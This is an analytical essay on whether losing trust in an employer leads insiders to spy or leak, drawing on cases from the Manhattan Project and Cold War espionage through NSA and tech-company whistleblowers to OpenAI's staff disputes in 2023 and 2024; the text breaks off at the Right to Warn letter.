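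Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had doubts about the same project in the same year, but he kept its secrets. He had joined because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, an essay excerpted in *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt that this betrayed an ally. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave.

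The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier claiming that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. Rotblat showed that parts of it were invented, and the chief conceded that it was worthless. The chief still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so officially he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland. Groves's security officers, who tapped telephones and read letters, had built a case against a man who only wanted to resign, but, as Wellerstein points out, they caught no spies at Los Alamos.

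Rotblat and Hall both saw the Soviet Union as an ally suffering the worst of the war, and both distrusted what the United States might do with the bomb. But Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, while Hall came from left-wing circles at Harvard and had a friend who could help him reach Soviet officials. Losing faith in the project was enough to make Rotblat leave. For Hall, believing in an alternative and having a way to contact it probably mattered as much as distrusting his own side.

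Holdren's *Retrospective: Joseph Rotblat* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Rotblat remembered other scientists who had also joined mainly because of the German threat. Some stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the bomb. Even those who did, then, usually kept working. Rotblat was ordered to keep quiet about his reasons for leaving, and this may have helped keep others on the project, because colleagues who shared his doubts could not find out that someone had acted on them.

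### Moscow's believers

The Cambridge spies also committed to a cause before they had access to secrets. Philby, Donald Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross moved in left-wing circles at Cambridge University in the 1930s, when unemployment was high and many students thought that only the Soviet Union would stand up to fascism. Soviet recruiters encouraged them to hide their politics and find jobs in the British government. Cairncross became one of Moscow's earliest sources on the British atomic programme, according to the historian John Earl Haynes in an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project.

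These men entered government service to betray it. Fairer managers or a more open Foreign Office would have made little difference to them. Their cases are better evidence that careful recruitment matters than that loyal employees become spies when they lose trust.

Two events in 1956 badly damaged the Soviet Union's appeal. In February its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced Stalin's crimes in a secret speech that soon leaked, and in November Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. The British Communist Party lost about a quarter of its members within two years. Kalugin, who later ran KGB operations against Western intelligence services, observed that the quality of Soviet espionage fell as the KGB ran out of ideological spies. His department had such trouble recruiting Western officials that it turned to corrupt officials in poorer countries, according to The Spectator (1994).

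*The Big Breach*, published by War on the Rocks, reports, however, that hundreds of Americans spied for Moscow out of belief between the 1930s and 1945, but only a "small trickle" did so over the next two decades. Most of the decline therefore came before Khrushchev's 1956 speech. In 1945 a Soviet cipher clerk in Ottawa and an American courier each exposed networks of agents, and in 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees. The Soviet Union had also turned from an ally into an enemy. The events of 1956 may explain why the number of people spying out of belief never recovered, but probably not why it first collapsed. Those events also did not change every believer's mind, since Philby stayed loyal to Moscow and fled there in 1963.

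### Soviet officials who changed sides

Oleg Gordievsky comes closest to the hypothesis's insider who believes in his institution, stops believing and then acts. He was a KGB officer in Copenhagen in August 1968, when Soviet tanks ended the reforms in Czechoslovakia, and he later said this was when he broke with the system. He began working for MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, in 1974, and said he asked for no money. British officers smuggled him out of the Soviet Union in 1985.

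Six years passed between the invasion of Czechoslovakia and Gordievsky's first work for the British. Kalugin, in the same service, also claimed that the invasion had disillusioned him, yet he stayed on and became a general. Disillusionment gave Gordievsky a motive, but he still needed a contact he trusted and a posting abroad where they could meet.

Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute, first approached CIA officers in 1977, but they ignored him for more than a year because they suspected a trap. He later supplied thousands of pages on Soviet aircraft and missiles. Stalin's police had executed his mother-in-law and imprisoned his father-in-law, and he told the CIA that he was a dissident at heart. He also bargained hard over pay, partly because he wanted proof that the Americans valued him. A researcher classifying spies by motive would have to choose between ideology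 and money. The KGB arrested him in 1985, probably after a tip from Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed CIA trainee who wanted revenge.

Vasili Mitrokhin worked in the KGB's archives, where he copied secret files by hand for about twelve years and hid the notes at his country house. He said that Khrushchev's speech, the invasion of Czechoslovakia and the treatment of dissidents had turned him against the service. He may also have held a grudge, because his superiors had moved him to the archives after his career as a field officer went badly. Although he was determined and ideologically motivated, he let no secrets out for years. He offered the notes to the British in 1992, when the Soviet Union no longer existed.

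None of the three could have resigned and criticised the government in a newspaper. In Hirschman's terms, they had almost no lawful exit or voice. Their low opinion of the Soviet Union gave them a reason to act, and its repression left espionage as one of the few ways to do so.

### Ames, Hanssen and Montes

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, had growing debts and was about to marry when he first sold secrets to the KGB in 1985. He charged $50,000, according to *Psychology of Espionage* (2017), a CIA article. In June he handed over the names of "virtually all Soviet agents" he knew of, he said in debriefings quoted by Smithsonian Magazine (2015). The KGB gave him $2 million. He later said he wanted the money for "what it said about me", which was that he was not a failure, so ego motivated him as well as money.

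After his arrest, Ames gave the court another reason, that American espionage was a "self-serving sham" run by careerists. This may have been an excuse, but contempt for the CIA could also have made the crime easier. Herbig lists a lack of internal constraints among the conditions for espionage, separately from motive. Perceived legitimacy may matter mainly as such a constraint, stopping a person in debt from selling secrets. If so, figures on motives understate its importance, because they record why people spied but not what would otherwise have held them back.

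Robert Hanssen is harder to fit to the hypothesis. He was an FBI agent, a devout Catholic and an outspoken anti-communist, and he sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 until 2001. Whatever he thought of the FBI, he did not prefer the government he helped. Herbig notes that he thrived on beating the system. A psychiatrist who interviewed him and two other spies concluded that a fear of failure usually lies beneath the wish for money.

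Ana Montes spied from conviction, decades after such spies had become rare. In the mid-1980s she was a clerk at the Justice Department who objected strongly to American policy in Central America. A fellow student introduced her to Cuban intelligence. She then joined the Defense Intelligence Agency and became its leading analyst on Cuba. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. She had taken no pay beyond expenses, and she told the judge that she had obeyed her conscience rather than the law. Like the Cambridge spies, she had turned against her government's policies before she took the job in which she did the most damage.

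### Other explanations for the pattern

The decline in ideological spying for Moscow shows mainly that Moscow lost its appeal. It does not show that American or British officials came to trust their own governments more, because someone who despises both sides has no ideological reason to spy for either. This complicates the simple account that the cases seem to support, in which Westerners spied for Moscow while they believed in communism, Soviet officials spied for the West once they stopped believing in it, and money replaced belief as the main motive.

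Soviet recruitment also changed. In the 1930s recruiters patiently looked for idealistic students, while by the 1980s the KGB could pay well for an officer who turned up with documents. Vetting also improved, and after the late 1940s a known Communist was much less likely to get a secret job. These changes would have reduced the number of ideological spies even if the number of sympathisers in the population had stayed the same.

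A skilled recruiter can even get secrets from someone who is not disloyal. Burkett (2013), in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, argues that CIA officers should think less about MICE and more about ordinary principles of persuasion, such as the urge to return a favour. One example is Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst. In Herbig's account, a friend paid for his meals and his gambling in Las Vegas, and promised him a job in Taiwan. Bergersen gave the friend secret information, believing it was going to Taiwan, but it was going to China.

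All these comparisons rest on spies who came to light. Klehr and Haynes's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* recounts how the FBI and US Army intelligence identified Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the bomb project, as a Soviet source, yet he escaped punishment. The FBI never charged Hall either, and at least two other spies in the project remain unidentified. In FOI's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022), Jonsson said of his European cases that the known convictions were only the visible part of a larger problem.

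The way spies are caught may also distort the recorded mix of motives. Investigators look for unexplained wealth, which an unpaid believer does not have, so ideological spies may be under-represented in any period. American codebreakers partly made up for this by reading Soviet telegrams from the 1940s, which exposed many agents who had never taken much money. No comparable collection of messages is public for the 1980s, which could explain some of the apparent shift from belief to money.

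The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to secrets ever commit treason. Far more people than that must have lost faith in their governments without spying. To tell whether disbelief raises the risk of spying, we would need to know how common it is among those who stayed loyal.

A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Across Herbig's whole period, divided loyalties were the main motive for 52 of the 209 spies, or about 25%. Suppose, generously to the hypothesis, that all 52 had lost faith in the United States and that none of the other spies had. If 10% of everyone with access had lost faith too, those people were three times as likely to spy as their colleagues:

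(25% ÷ 10%) ÷ (75% ÷ 90%) = 3

If 5% of people who never spied had lost faith in their government, the figure is about six. If 25% had, it is one, meaning that disbelief made no difference. Herbig's study was not designed to measure opinion among people who never spied, so her data are compatible with any of these answers.

### Leaving a company and betraying a country

The motives for betraying a government may apply to companies more readily than the circumstances do. *All About MICE*, from the security association ASIS, applies the same four motives to employees whom a competitor or a foreign state recruits. But an AI researcher who loses faith in her employer can resign, and another developer will often pay her more. Tolkachev had no such choice, and even Rotblat had to ask permission to leave. Because leaving is easier for them, disillusioned employees will probably steal secrets less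 often than disillusioned Soviet officials did. The history of espionage is also a poor guide to how many of them will quit.

Employees also owe a company no allegiance. Few people regard a move to a competitor as treason, and a rival can learn much of what an engineer knows by hiring her. Shame about betrayal therefore protects a company less than it protects a state. A company may depend more than a state does on whether its staff think it deserves to have its secrets kept.

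If a foreign government approaches the same engineer, she has to consider her loyalty to her country as well as to the company. Even if she despises the company, she may refuse because she will not harm her country. A colleague who admires the company may still agree to help because he has family ties abroad or because, like Bergersen, he has misunderstood where the information is going. Employees' trust in a developer affects only their loyalty to the company, so it should do more to prevent angry disclosures at home than to stop a foreign intelligence service from recruiting them.

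## What happened when staff of secret agencies and technology companies lost faith in their employers?

Leakers, unlike spies, want the public to learn what they disclose, and many hope the publicity will make their employer change. Several of the best known say they went to the press because complaining had failed, or because they had seen colleagues punished for complaining. Their employers then guarded information more closely, which could give the remaining staff another reason to distrust them. If this sequence is common, employers could prevent some leaks by handling complaints better. The sequence fits some famous cases much better than others.

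### Ellsberg and the senators

Daniel Ellsberg worked at the Pentagon in 1964 and 1965, while officials there were planning the bombing of North Vietnam. He later helped write the Pentagon Papers, a secret 7,000-page history of American policy in the Vietnam War. He concluded that one administration after another had escalated a war that its own officials thought hopeless, and had deceived the public about it. In October 1969 he began to photocopy the study.

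Ellsberg tried for more than a year to get Congress to release the study. *Pentagon Papers*, an extract from his memoir, describes how J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, welcomed the documents and then hesitated. An aide feared that the executive branch would stop sharing classified material with the Senate if Fulbright published any. By December 1970 Fulbright was asking, "Isn't it after all only history?", and the aide suggested trying the New York Times. Ellsberg sounded out another senator, Gaylord Nelson, but found him too resigned to be worth asking. George McGovern, who was running for president, promised to put the study in the Senate record but telephoned a week later to say that he couldn't.

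Congress is an external channel, and Ellsberg did not think the law treated giving secrets to a senator any differently from giving them to a newspaper. He hoped only that a prominent senator's support would make prosecutors hesitate. He also told Nelson that he regretted not doing more to stop the war while at the Pentagon. Because it was legislators who turned him away, his case is only weak evidence about what happens when an employer ignores a complaint.

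The Times published its first report on 13 June 1971. Two days later a federal court temporarily stopped it from printing more. UMass Amherst's *Wouldn’t you go to prison to help end this war?* describes this as the government's first attempt to prevent a newspaper from publishing. The Supreme Court soon sided with the press. President Nixon's staff set up a secret unit, the "plumbers", to stop leaks, and according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation its work culminated in the Watergate break-in. The case against Ellsberg collapsed when it emerged that the government had spied on him.

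The Washington Post's reporting on Watergate relied partly on leaks from Mark Felt, the FBI's second most senior official. Felt objected on principle to White House interference in the investigation, and he also had a personal grievance because Nixon had passed him over for director.

### The NSA staff who complained officially

Around 2000, Bill Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis were promoting a surveillance system called ThinThread inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. ThinThread would collect and sort internet traffic and mask information about Americans. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, instead chose Trailblazer, a larger project that an outside contractor would develop. According to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017), Hayden's lawyers worried that ThinThread would not work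 on a global scale and would gather too much about Americans. ThinThread's supporters thought the agency was wasting money and endangering privacy. They also distrusted the decision because some of Hayden's senior officials had come from the contractor.

In 2002 the three men, who had left the agency, and Diane Roark, who worked for the House Intelligence Committee, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, supported them but did not sign the complaint because, according to Common Dreams (2012), he feared retaliation. He became the main witness. He gave the auditors documents and, by his own account, visited their temporary office about twelve times in eighteen months.

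The auditors largely agreed with the complaint. Their December 2004 report, described in POGO's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste*, found that the agency was using resources inefficiently and might be building a less capable system at a higher cost. Trailblazer failed after costing $1.2 billion, CBS News reported. But the public saw no version of the audit until 2011, so for years the people who had complained could not cite it.

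They discussed going to the press, which Wiebe called "the nuclear option". Drake went to the Baltimore Sun without telling the others, and it published a series of articles in 2006. By then the FBI was looking for the sources of a New York Times story about warrantless wiretapping. In 2007 its agents searched the homes of all five. Courthouse News reported that Roark, who later sued, had sworn she was not the source of the published stories. Prosecutors charged only Drake, who told the FBI that he had given the Sun unclassified information and might have included something classified. In 2011 they dropped ten felony counts in return for his guilty plea to a misdemeanour. He had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

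Whether the government was punishing Drake for his complaint is still disputed. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* confirmed that the law protected what he told the auditors. It found no reprisal, because the officials who suspended his clearance knew about the leak inquiry but not about his help with the audit. But the investigators did not examine his claim that managers had sidelined him in 2004 and 2005, the period that matters most here because it came before the newspaper articles.

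John Crane, a former assistant inspector general who had handled whistleblower cases, accused his superiors in the inspector general's office of obstructing justice and probably destroying evidence. In 2016 the federal Office of Special Counsel found a "substantial likelihood" that his charges were true, according to The Nation. Drake's failure to win redress was not unusual. Investigators who reviewed 190 complaints of reprisal at six intelligence agencies found that the agencies had ruled for the whistleblower only once. Some complaints were surely groundless, but an employee who knew that figure would have had little reason to trust the process.

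### Did Snowden complain first?

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of classified files in 2013. He believed the agency was spying on ordinary people on a vast scale and hiding this from the public. He has repeatedly cited the treatment of Binney and Drake to explain why he went to the press. In an online Q&A a few days after he revealed his identity, quoted by Jonjic-Beitter, he said that "draconian responses simply build better whistleblowers". In Angwin's *My Q&A with Edward Snowden about Binney and Big Data*, he praised Binney for following all the rules and said that those who challenge the system find "armed agents" in their bathrooms.

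Snowden also took evidence with him, apparently because he had learned from what happened to earlier complainants. Tom Devine, a lawyer whose organisation has represented both Snowden and Drake, told The Nation that officials could deny what those complainants said because the evidence was classified. If Devine is right, punishing people who complained without documents led to a much larger disclosure later.

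Snowden told the European Parliament in March 2014 that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials and that none of them had acted. He added that, as a contractor, he had no protection under whistleblower law. The NSA said it had found only one relevant email, and released it that May. In the email, Snowden asked the agency's lawyers whether a training course was right to imply that presidential orders have the same force as laws passed by Congress. A lawyer replied that an order cannot override a statute. Dilanian reported for the Associated Press that, according to the White House, searches had found no other contact related to Snowden's claims.

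VICE News later sued for the internal records and received more than 800 pages. They show that, about an hour after the release, staff reminded colleagues of other contacts between Snowden and the agency's compliance office. He had gone to an official's desk, upset, to complain that a test on surveillance rules contained trick questions. The previous year, he had helped the office with a faulty document template. Five days after the release, a senior official apologised to the NSA's director for leaving him "insufficiently informed". The staff also could not promise that they had obtained all of Snowden's emails.

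None of the contacts they found was a complaint that the agency was breaking the law. The dates also raise doubts about Snowden's account. The journalists say he first approached one of them four months before he sent the email. The House Intelligence Committee found that he started mass downloads in July 2012, a few weeks after a quarrel with managers and eight months before the congressional testimony that he later called his breaking point.

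The committee concluded that Snowden was a disgruntled employee and not a whistleblower. According to FAS (2016), the journalist Barton Gellman found numerous false statements in the published summary of its report, though Gellman was hardly neutral, since he had published stories from Snowden's files. The Intercept (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics vehemently denied the committee's conclusions. Snowden may well have voiced doubts in conversation, since some co-workers remembered him talking about the Constitution and online privacy. But the available records don't support his claim to have exhausted the official routes. He more likely decided early that they were useless, partly because of what had happened to Drake.

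The agency responded by tightening security, but four of its planned network improvements were still unfinished in August 2016, according to the House committee. The leaks continued, and in 2017 Reality Winner, another NSA contractor, mailed a classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 election to The Intercept.

### Schulte's revenge

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA. The Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* traces his crime to an office dispute. In March 2016 managers moved him to another branch after a conflict with a fellow developer. He then used his administrator powers to regain control of a project he had lost. Managers noticed, warned him, and took those powers away from all the developers. But he had secretly left a session open on one of the servers, and on 20 April, after his colleagues had gone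 home, he used it to copy the archive of hacking tools. He later sent the archive to WikiLeaks.

Prosecutors said he wanted revenge for how the agency had treated him. He wrote about an "information war" against the government and about ending American "occupation across the world" only when he was in jail, two years after the theft. Nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that he had tried to report wrongdoing or that the files exposed any. He may have thought his managers unfair, which is very different from believing, as Ellsberg did, that the government was prolonging a hopeless war.

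The theft also took very little ingenuity. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that developers shared administrator passwords and that the network had no system for monitoring users. The agency learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it a year later. The task force called for strict limits on who could see such tools, and admitted that the agency had failed to act on warning signs about an employee. Schulte's sentence is the longest so far for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying, according to RCFP's *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*, although it also covers his collection of child abuse images.

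### Google before and after 2018

Google's employees used to have far more freedom to argue with management than anyone at the NSA. In 2018 many of them learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from drones. Nearly 4,000 signed an internal petition to cancel the contract and refuse future military work, and about a dozen resigned. One of those who resigned, whose complaint was as much about the process as the contract, told Gizmodo (2018) they were "less and less impressed" with how the company was listening to people's concerns.

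Common Dreams (2018) reported that on 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Several people who knew of the announcement described it to The Intercept (2018) the same day and said Google had not promised to refuse other military AI work. A week later the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Staff kept talking to reporters even while their protest was succeeding, at least for the moment.

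Two months later The Intercept published leaked plans for Dragonfly, a search engine that would censor results for users in China. Only a few hundred Google employees had known about it. About 1,400 employees signed a letter saying they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned and criticised the project publicly. When executives discussed Dragonfly at a company meeting that August, someone inside relayed their remarks to a New York Times reporter, who posted them online during the meeting. Google told the Senate in July 2019 that it had ended the project.

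Bloomberg reported in February 2019 that 74% of staff had expressed confidence in Google's leadership in the company's annual survey, down 18 points in a year. Dragonfly and Maven may have contributed to the fall, but so may Google's handling of sexual harassment, over which 20,000 employees had walked out.

Google then became less open. In 2019 it discouraged political arguments at work and replaced its weekly question-and-answer meeting with a monthly one about business and products. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said leaks from the weekly meetings were one reason for the change. That November the company fired four employees, several of them activists, for what it called breaches of data security. US labour regulators later accused it of firing activists unlawfully. In 2024 it fired about fifty people after protests against a cloud contract with Israel, and in 2025 it dropped its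 promise not to build AI for weapons.

In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) compared the protests with those of 2018 and found that employees now appeared to have limited leverage. A director who left in June said that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*).

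Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, tried to stop the agreement from inside. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* recounts how he lobbied the senior scientist Jeff Dean over lunch, messaged the CEO and proposed a framework that nobody evaluated. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in. After Google signed, Turner left and published his account under his own name.

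Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at the same laboratory, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) attributed her decision to current military contracts, not to fears about future AI. Liguori told the BBC that she had lost confidence in the company's commitment to its stated values, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview. She also said that colleagues were afraid of retaliation and unable to speak, and that in principle she could never criticise Google for the rest of her life. Google replied that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns safely and that its policies forbid retaliation.

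### Facebook's internal research

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 to work against election misinformation. After the 2020 American election, the company broke up her team and spread its work among other teams. She later said this was when she stopped trusting the company to spend what was needed to make the product safe. Before leaving in May 2021, she photographed tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. Some described research suggesting that Instagram, which Facebook owned, made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

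Other employees had written much of this material to alert their managers. Haugen disclosed what they had found and how little, in her view, the company had done about it. She gave documents to the Wall Street Journal, filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (which regulates American financial markets), and testified to the Senate. This was clearly whistleblowing, and the complaints to the regulator gave her some legal protection.

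Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told staff that Frances Haugen's account painted a false picture of the company. A spokeswoman said Haugen had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. Within days of her testimony, Facebook made some internal discussion groups on safety and elections private, and someone promptly leaked the announcement of the change. Large parts of the workforce had previously been able to read these groups.

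Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, wrote to Zuckerberg on the day Haugen testified to warn him about harm to teenagers. Béjar said he went public two years later because the company had not acted on his warning. His case fits the sequence better than Haugen's because he raised his concerns with the chief executive and waited before going public.

### Microsoft and Meta in 2025

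Since at least 2024, some Microsoft employees had objected to the company's sales of cloud computing to the Israeli military, circulating petitions and interrupting company events. Microsoft fired several protesters. Staff also found that it was blocking emails containing words such as "Gaza", and the company described the blocking as a limit on mass political messages. In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see everything its customers did.

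In August the Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. They relied partly on leaked company documents and interviews with people at Microsoft. The company ordered a second review, this time by an outside law firm. It also dismissed protesters again, including two who had occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. In September it cut off some of the unit's services.

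The leak achieved what more than a year of protest had not, so employees may conclude that publicity outside the company moves management more than protest does. Microsoft also added a way for staff to request a review of how its technology is used, anonymously if they wish. A sensible employer that wanted fewer leaks would do the same, but adding a request form cannot quickly change employees' minds about what works.

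At Meta, Facebook's parent company, the best-known leaks of early 2025 concerned what executives told staff. The company had just loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its diversity programmes. In January, Zuckerberg complained at a staff meeting that everything he said leaked, and he promised to be less open. His remarks leaked, as did a senior executive's memo warning that leakers would lose their jobs. In February, Meta dismissed about twenty people for sharing confidential information and said it expected to dismiss more.

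Meta did not publish why those twenty employees leaked. Some may have objected to the new policies, while others may have enjoyed being useful to a reporter. A few weeks later Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, published a critical memoir. Meta used a non-disparagement agreement to stop her from promoting it, but the book became a bestseller.

### How well the sequence holds

Only some of the disclosures followed a complaint that had clearly failed. Ellsberg's, Drake's and Béjar's did, and so did disclosure at Microsoft, if petitions count as complaints. Snowden had approached a journalist before he wrote to the NSA's lawyers, and Schulte had no wrongdoing to report. At Google, most staff learned of Dragonfly from the leak, so they could not have complained about it beforehand.

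Employers tightened secrecy more regularly. But any organisation that loses thousands of documents will try to stop it from happening again, whether or not its staff trust it, so tighter secrecy is poor evidence of a breakdown in trust. Tighter secrecy may even be overdue, as it was on the CIA's network.

Snowden's remarks about Drake are the clearest evidence that a harsh response leads to further leaks. They helped to justify his own leak, but he made them soon after it and has stuck to them since. The evidence from Google is weaker than it first looks. Confidence in its leaders fell before the company ended its weekly meetings, so the restrictions cannot have caused that fall. Liguori's description, seven years later, of a fearful workforce is one person's view, and she said she resigned over the military contracts.

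Access, as well as distrust, helps explain these disclosures. Snowden was a systems administrator for part of his time at the NSA, Schulte could reach the backups, and Haugen could read research from teams she had never worked with. A colleague with the same doubts but narrower access would have had less to disclose. Because everyone in these cases had both lost faith and had access, the effects of the two cannot be separated.

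As with the known spies, people remember these cases because somebody disclosed something, so the cases cannot show how often distrust leads to leaking. In two of them, though, some of the people who did not leak are known. Five people supported the complaint about Trailblazer. They held similar beliefs and saw the same disappointing result, but only Drake is known to have gone to the Baltimore Sun. The other four held back, although they no longer trusted the agency's leaders and had talked about the press. Binney spoke out after the raids.

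The Maven petition involved a larger group. Nearly 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees signed it, or less than 5%, and about a dozen of the signatories (0.3%) resigned. Nobody knows how many leaked, but even if forty did, the other 99% would have objected enough to sign and still kept Google's secrets. Signing a petition is a mild form of distrust, however, and in 2018 Google's staff could still hope that it would work.

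## How did trust and disclosure change at OpenAI between 2023 and 2026?

Outsiders know more about staff disputes at OpenAI than at almost any other AI developer. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and later added a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Most of the employees who publicly turned against its leaders between 2023 and 2026 seem to have lost trust in them before disclosing anything. Some disclosures, and the company's responses to them, then gave other employees reasons for distrust. But OpenAI also became much larger, richer and more closely watched, which would probably have led to more disclosures even if trust had stayed the same.

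### The board against the staff

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but giving no examples. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, soon offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who joined him. By 20 November more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to take Microsoft's offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

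The board had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but most employees did not regard its decision as legitimate. The signatories wrote that the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI and had never backed up their allegations with written evidence. They also complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A director could have believed this in good faith, because the nonprofit's duty was to humanity, not to investors or staff, but saying it was a poor way to win over employees.

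Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI had announced in March that a law firm's review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety, and that his conduct had not made it necessary. Employees had neither account when they chose sides. If the board had explained its decision on the first day, it might have kept more of them on its side, or at least persuaded them to wait.

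The revolt is hard to interpret because employees had money at stake and could see which of their colleagues had signed the letter. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal would probably have collapsed without Altman. The more than 90% of employees who signed must have included people who admired Altman, people protecting their shares and people who did not want to stand out, but the total doesn't show how many signed for each reason. It would help to know whether new employees with little equity signed as readily as those who stood to become rich.

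In Hirschman's terms, the staff threatened exit to strengthen their voice. The threat also posed unusually little risk to OpenAI's secrets, because Microsoft already had a licence to much of its technology.

Altman's return confirmed his authority for most employees, but some of those working on safety stopped accepting it. The Decoder, citing Vox, counted at least seven departures among staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks) in the six months after the crisis, amid a reported loss of trust in Altman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that his concerns about the company's culture had begun before the crisis, but that the removal of three directors focused on AGI safety was decisive for him.

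### Dismissals and resignations in 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. Aschenbrenner had been on the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had also worked on safety.

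Aschenbrenner later said that he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and had shared it with members of the board. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, which he described as normal practice at the time. By his account, quoted in *OpenAI #8*, a 2024 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company told him that he would have received only a warning if he hadn't shared the security memo. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Both sides may be partly right, since a manager who is already annoyed with an employee may punish a real breach more harshly. But if Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI punished him partly for reporting a concern internally to the people with the most authority to act on it.

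Sutskever resigned in May, and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, followed within hours. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had struggled to get computing power, though OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of what it had secured. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reaffirmed their commitment to safety and said that making a new technology safe for the first time was not easy, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Leike's complaint was a performance challenge, since he still accepted OpenAI's purpose. Two weeks later he joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff.

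Fortune (2024) reported in October that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August. Its sources also said that employees had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which was released in May. OpenAI has said it did not cut corners on that launch. Miles Brundage, who advised on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI, left in October. He wanted to publish more freely. OpenAI split his team among other teams. Kokotajlo had described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what they could publish.

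### The exit agreements

Former employees had been saying less than they might have, because most had signed away the right to criticise the company. When people left, OpenAI asked them to sign a release that contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares in the company's profits that they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salary.

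Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He said publicly that he had given it up. On 17 May 2024, the day of Leike's criticism, Vox reported on the agreements. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. A few days later Vox published leaked company documents, some of which set out the company's power to take back equity and bore Altman's signature. This made his explanation harder to believe, though he may not have read every clause. OpenAI then began telling former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

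The agreements make the years before May 2024 hard to assess. Few former employees had criticised OpenAI in public, but outsiders could not tell whether they were content or afraid of losing their money.

Within a week, the company dropped terms that departing employees had been signing for years. As with the leak about Microsoft's work for the Israeli military, staff learned that publicity could make management act quickly. Employees who were still loyal to OpenAI also learned that their employer had been willing to use their earnings to silence them.

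### The Right to Warn letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn* appeared on 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Vox's first article. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names.

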